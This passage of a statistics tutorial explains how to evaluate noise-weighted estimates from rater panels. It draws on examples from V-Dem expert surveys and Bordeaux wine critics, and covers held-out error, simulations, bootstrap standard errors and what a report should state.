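Mean absolute error and median absolute error have no such relation, and the three measures can disagree. Here are the absolute errors of two fits on the same five hidden ratings:

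| | Five absolute errors | Median | Mean | Mean squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted fit | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.0, 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Weighted fit | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.1, 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

The weights reduce the median error by 20%, leave the mean error unchanged, and raise the mean squared error by 18%, so someone who reported only the median would recommend them.

The best prediction also depends on the error measure. Expected squared error is lowest when the prediction is the mean of the possible outcomes, and expected absolute error is lowest when it is their median. If 60% of raters would give a note a 1 and the rest a 0, predicting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.24 and an expected absolute error of 0.48. Predicting 1 gives 0.40 on both measures, which is worse by squared error but better by absolute error. A fit that pushes its predictions towards the ends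 of the scale can therefore lower the absolute error while its item values get worse.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that two error measures can rank the same forecasters differently. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared a forecaster who knew the true mean for each day with a pessimist who always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a higher mean squared error (7.61 against 5.07). Gneiting recommends either choosing the error measure in advance or naming the quantity to forecast and using a measure that suits it. The additive model defines an item's value as a mean, so squared error is a suitable measure.

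Small gains are hard to detect by any measure. Let $\Delta$ be the reduction in estimation error from correct weights. For one hidden rating, the difference between the two fits' squared errors averages $\Delta$, but its standard deviation is about $2\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}$, where $\sigma$ is the rater's noise standard deviation. The average difference is twice its standard error only when the number of hidden ratings reaches

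$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta}$$

In a typical laboratory panel of 24 raters, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.45 and $\Delta$ about 0.0026, so the test needs roughly 2,800 hidden ratings. Hiding a fifth of the panel's ratings of 160 clips provides only 768, and with that many the expected improvement is about the same size as its standard error. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that the weights did not help.

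### Better predictions from worse item values

Everything above depends on the hidden noise being independent of the ratings in the fit. Take again the five equally noisy raters of whom three trained together, so that any two of the trio have errors with a correlation of 0.8. Estimated weights favour the trio. Now hide one rating at a time and predict it from the other four, using weights estimated from other items:

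| Mean squared error | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting raters 1 to 3 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Predicting raters 4 and 5 | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| Average over all five raters | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Average that uses the estimated weights | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Item values, from all five raters | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The weights lower the average prediction error by 7% but raise the error of the estimated item values by 50%. Predictions improve for the trio because its members share mistakes, so the mistakes of two members help predict the third's. Predictions get worse for raters 4 and 5, as expected, because their errors are independent.

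In the fourth row, the held-out score also uses the weights. The apparent improvement grows from 7% to 19% because this score gives the most weight to the raters whom the weighted fit follows most closely. An analyst should weight every held-out rating equally in the score and report errors separately for raters with high and low weights. If the errors fall only for raters with high weights, the weighted fit may only be matching that group's ratings.

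A stricter test compares the estimates with ratings from people outside the original panel. If a second group, trained elsewhere, rates the same items, the analyst can check whether the weighted or unweighted estimates better predict its ratings. This group is less likely to share the first panel's errors, but the test will not detect any errors the two groups do share.

### Simulating ratings with known item values

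A simulation supplies the true values that real ratings lack:

1. Fit the model and keep its item values, biases and noise variances, along with the record of who rated what.
2. Generate new ratings from those values for the same pairs of raters and items, rounding and capping them as the real form does.
3. Run both methods from the beginning, including the estimation of the variances.
4. Compare each method's item values with the ones that generated the ratings, and repeat a few hundred times.

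The variances estimated in step 1 include chance errors, so they differ from each other more than the true variances do, and the simulation will exaggerate the benefit of weighting. With ten clips and the typical laboratory spread, equal weights would appear to raise the variance of the combined estimate by 49% in a large simulated panel, when the true increase is 16%. Shrinking the estimated variances towards a typical value before step 2 removes most of this exaggeration.

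These simulated ratings obey every assumption of the model. The next step is to break one assumption at a time by giving three raters a common error, making some items harder to rate, making some raters' scores change only half as much with quality, or shuffling some people's scores, as the simulations of video panels did. The analyst can increase each fault gradually to find how large it must be before the plain average is more accurate than the weighted one, and then judge whether the fault could be that large in the real panel.

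Political scientists have done this for V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy by surveying thousands of country experts. In *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2023) simulated 1,445 experts rating freedom from political killings on a five-point scale. The simulated data covered 26,120 combinations of country and year and kept the real pattern of which experts rated which cases. They varied the distribution of the true values, the way experts turn perceptions into scores, and how much experts differ in reliability and use of the scale. They ran each of the eight resulting combinations three times.

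They compared simple averages and medians with two kinds of model. The first gives each expert a shift, a stretch and a noise variance. The second gives each expert a noise level and a set of thresholds between adjacent scores. They tested a basic and a hierarchical version of each. The hierarchical version pulls an expert's use of the scale towards that of other experts, especially those who mainly rate the same country.

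The average was about as accurate as the hierarchical models when the experts differed little. When they differed a lot, the hierarchical models were more accurate, and their 95% intervals contained the true value more often than the average's did. The basic versions never outperformed the hierarchical ones, probably because there were too few ratings to estimate each expert separately. The median usually did worse than the average. It was slightly better only when the true values were evenly spread, the experts differed little and their scores followed the shift-and-stretch model.

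The 2023 simulations were a hard test for the hierarchical models because they dropped the models' assumption that experts on the same country use the scale in similar ways. *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018) had built that assumption into its simulations. The 2023 simulations don't isolate the effect of weighting, because the models correct for use of the scale as well as for noise. Marquardt and Pemstein expect smaller differences between methods when more than five experts rate each case. V-Dem's team published a new edition of its model in March 2026 (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, *The V–Dem Measurement Model*).

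### The wine critics and their outside measures

Carayol and Jackson (2024) combine simulations with outside measures in their study of wine ratings, *Finding the Wise and the Wisdom in a Crowd*. The figures here come from the January 2021 draft (Carayol and Jackson, 2021).

Carayol and Jackson use the additive model and the two-stage estimate. The first regression estimates the critics' noise variances, and a second, weighted regression gives the final estimates of the wines' qualities and the critics' biases. They stop there because further rounds can drive one critic's variance to zero. The method also requires overlapping ratings that connect all the critics. If one group rated only Bordeaux and another only Burgundy, we couldn't tell whether high Burgundy scores came from good wines or generous critics.

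The first example is the 1976 Paris wine tasting, in which eleven judges scored ten red wines. Stag's Leap of Napa Valley won with an unweighted average of 14.14, against 13.64 for Château Montrose. The weighted estimate puts Montrose first, 13.93 to 13.89, because the three judges who strongly preferred Stag's Leap have the three largest estimated variances.

Neither order is reliable. The 0.04-point difference has a standard error of about 1.0 if we treat the estimated variances as exact. Those variances may also differ mostly by chance. Multiplying their mean by the mean of their inverses gives 1.30, and eleven equally noisy judges rating ten wines each would give about 1.26 on average. Carayol and Jackson acknowledge that there is no known truth to compare the rankings with.

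They also ran simulations based on this tasting, with noise standard deviations drawn evenly between the smallest and largest estimates. With ten wines, the weighted method ranked the wines more accurately than the average in 51% of runs and less accurately in 40%. It was more accurate in 95% of runs with 100 wines and in every run with 1,000. Because the range comes from estimates based on only ten wines, even the 51% is probably too high.

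The main dataset has 45,446 ratings of 6,346 Bordeaux wines by 19 critics, who tasted the wines before bottling. Carayol and Jackson rescaled each critic's scores to run from 0 to 100. The critics' estimated biases ranged from −22 to +14 points, and their estimated noise variances ranged from 40 for Jean-Marc Quarin to 150 for Jacques Dupont.

In simulations with the same pattern of ratings, the method's mean squared error was 41% lower than the plain average's, with reductions in individual runs ranging from 11% to 76%. Most of that gain probably comes from subtracting biases, which the plain average does not do. In the simulations, the mean noise variance times the mean inverse noise variance is 1.24, so even perfect weights could remove only about 20% of the error due to noise. With about seven ratings per wine, subtracting the biases and averaging equally should lower the total error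 by roughly 32%, and the weights would add the remaining nine points. For the 19 critics' own estimated variances, the same product is only 1.11, since most of them are closer to the middle than the simulated ones. The public *Replication package for "Finding the Wise and the Wisdom in a Crowd"* (2024) should allow others to run the missing comparison with a bias-corrected plain average.

For Bordeaux, there were two outside measures. One was the price of the wines in restaurants in Hong Kong, New York and Paris. The estimated qualities predicted these prices well, even after controlling for the scores of the famous critics Robert Parker and Jancis Robinson. The scores of critics with lower estimated noise also tended to track prices more closely, which supports the variance estimates.

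Prices don't show that the weights beat a plain average, though. When Carayol and Jackson put both into one regression, a 1% higher average rating went with a 1.9% higher price, and a 1% higher weighted estimate went with a 0.7% higher price. The first coefficient was 5.4 times its standard error and the second only 1.9 times, yet the draft's conclusion describes the average as insignificant. The two measures are so similar that it is hard to separate their effects in a regression, but the limited evidence favours the average. Prices are also an imperfect test because buyers read critics' scores, so a score can raise a price even if it is wrong.

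The other outside measure came from six of the critics tasting the same wines again. Across 12,739 new ratings, critics tended to move towards the estimated quality, even after controlling for their first score. This shows that the estimates contain information that a critic's first score lacks. A plain average of the other critics' scores would too, but the draft's tables of new ratings don't compare it with the weighted estimates.

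One test also shows the danger of scoring a model with its own weights. To test whether critics treat left-bank and right-bank wines differently, Carayol and Jackson compared the weighted squared residuals of a single model with those of separate models for each bank. Each model used its own weights, and the difference was highly significant. But when each critic's weight is the inverse of their average squared residual, the weighted total depends only on the number of ratings and the simple average of the critics' variances, so a critic with 400 ratings counts as much as one with 4,000. Comparing the models on held-out ratings with equal weights would have been a better test.

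A good outside measure depends on the items' true values and not on the ratings. Weather during the growing season comes closer to this than price does, and *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality* uses it to assess critics and amateurs on the wine app Vivino. The measure needn't be accurate, as long as its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. Suppose true item values have a variance of 4 and the outside measure correlates with them at 0.6. For the standard panel, with noise variances of 1, 4 and 9, the measure's correlation would be 0.51 with the plain averages and 0.55 with the best weighted means.

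### Standard errors when the weights are estimates

The usual standard error of a weighted mean, $\sqrt{1/\sum_i(1/\hat\sigma_i^2)}$, is too small because it treats the estimated variances as exact. If a rater's variance is underestimated by chance, that rater gets too much weight, which raises the true error, and the low estimate also reduces the reported error.

In a large panel with normal noise and weights from separate ratings, the size of the problem is easy to calculate. With $\nu$ degrees of freedom per rater, the sum of inverse variances is too large by a factor of $\nu/(\nu-2)$ on average, so the reported variance is about $(\nu-2)/\nu$ times the minimum. The actual variance is $(\nu-2)/(\nu-4)$ times the minimum. Dividing the first by the second gives

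$$\frac{\text{reported variance}}{\text{actual variance}} \approx \frac{\nu-4}{\nu}$$

With 10 degrees of freedom, the ratio is 0.6, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 87% of the time. With 50 degrees of freedom, the ratio is 0.92, and with 159 it is 0.97.

The bootstrap avoids the formula by drawing new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies between them. Drawing single ratings is a mistake, because ratings by the same person or of the same item are related. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) draws raters and items separately and keeps the drawn raters' ratings of the drawn items. If a draw includes Ana twice and clip 1 three times, Ana's rating of clip 1 appears six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains this rule with a similar example.

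The difference is large even for a simple mean. In a complete table with $I$ raters and $J$ items, the mean of all the ratings has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{I}+\frac{\tau^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2}{IJ}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the biases and $\tau^2$ that of the item values. Drawing single ratings effectively divides all three terms by $IJ$. For 24 typical laboratory raters and 160 clips spread evenly from 1 to 5, the true standard error is 0.115. Drawing single ratings gives about 0.022, while drawing raters and items gives about 0.115, in line with the true figure. For large tables with many gaps, Owen shows that the second method overstates the variance a little, and cites a proof by Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap is exact even for complete tables.

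For weighted estimates, the analyst should repeat the whole procedure on every resampled table, including estimating the variances and weights, so that the spread of the results includes the uncertainty in the weights. To get a standard error for one clip's value, it makes sense to keep the clips fixed and resample only the raters. To test whether the weights reduce prediction error for new people and new clips, the analyst should resample both raters and clips, and should separate the hidden ratings before resampling so that copies of one rating can't end up in both the fitting data and the test data.

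Resampling raters works badly in very small panels. With three raters, 78% of the resampled panels include someone at least twice, and because the copies agree perfectly, that person gets too much weight. Simulating new ratings from the fitted model is safer for panels this small. If some raters trained together, the analyst should resample them as a group, since drawing them one by one treats their shared errors as independent.

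### What to report

A report on weighted ratings should state:

- how many raters and items there were, and how many ratings the least active rater gave
- how the analyst estimated the variances, with any floor, shrinkage or repeated rounds, and the largest weight that resulted
- the held-out mean squared error of the weighted fit and of a plain average with the same biases subtracted, with an interval for the difference
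- whether the holdout was random or later in time, and whether any hidden ratings influenced the weights
- which assumptions the simulations broke, and how badly, before the plain average did better
- which outside measure the analyst used, or that none was available
- whether the standard errors allow for uncertainty in the weights
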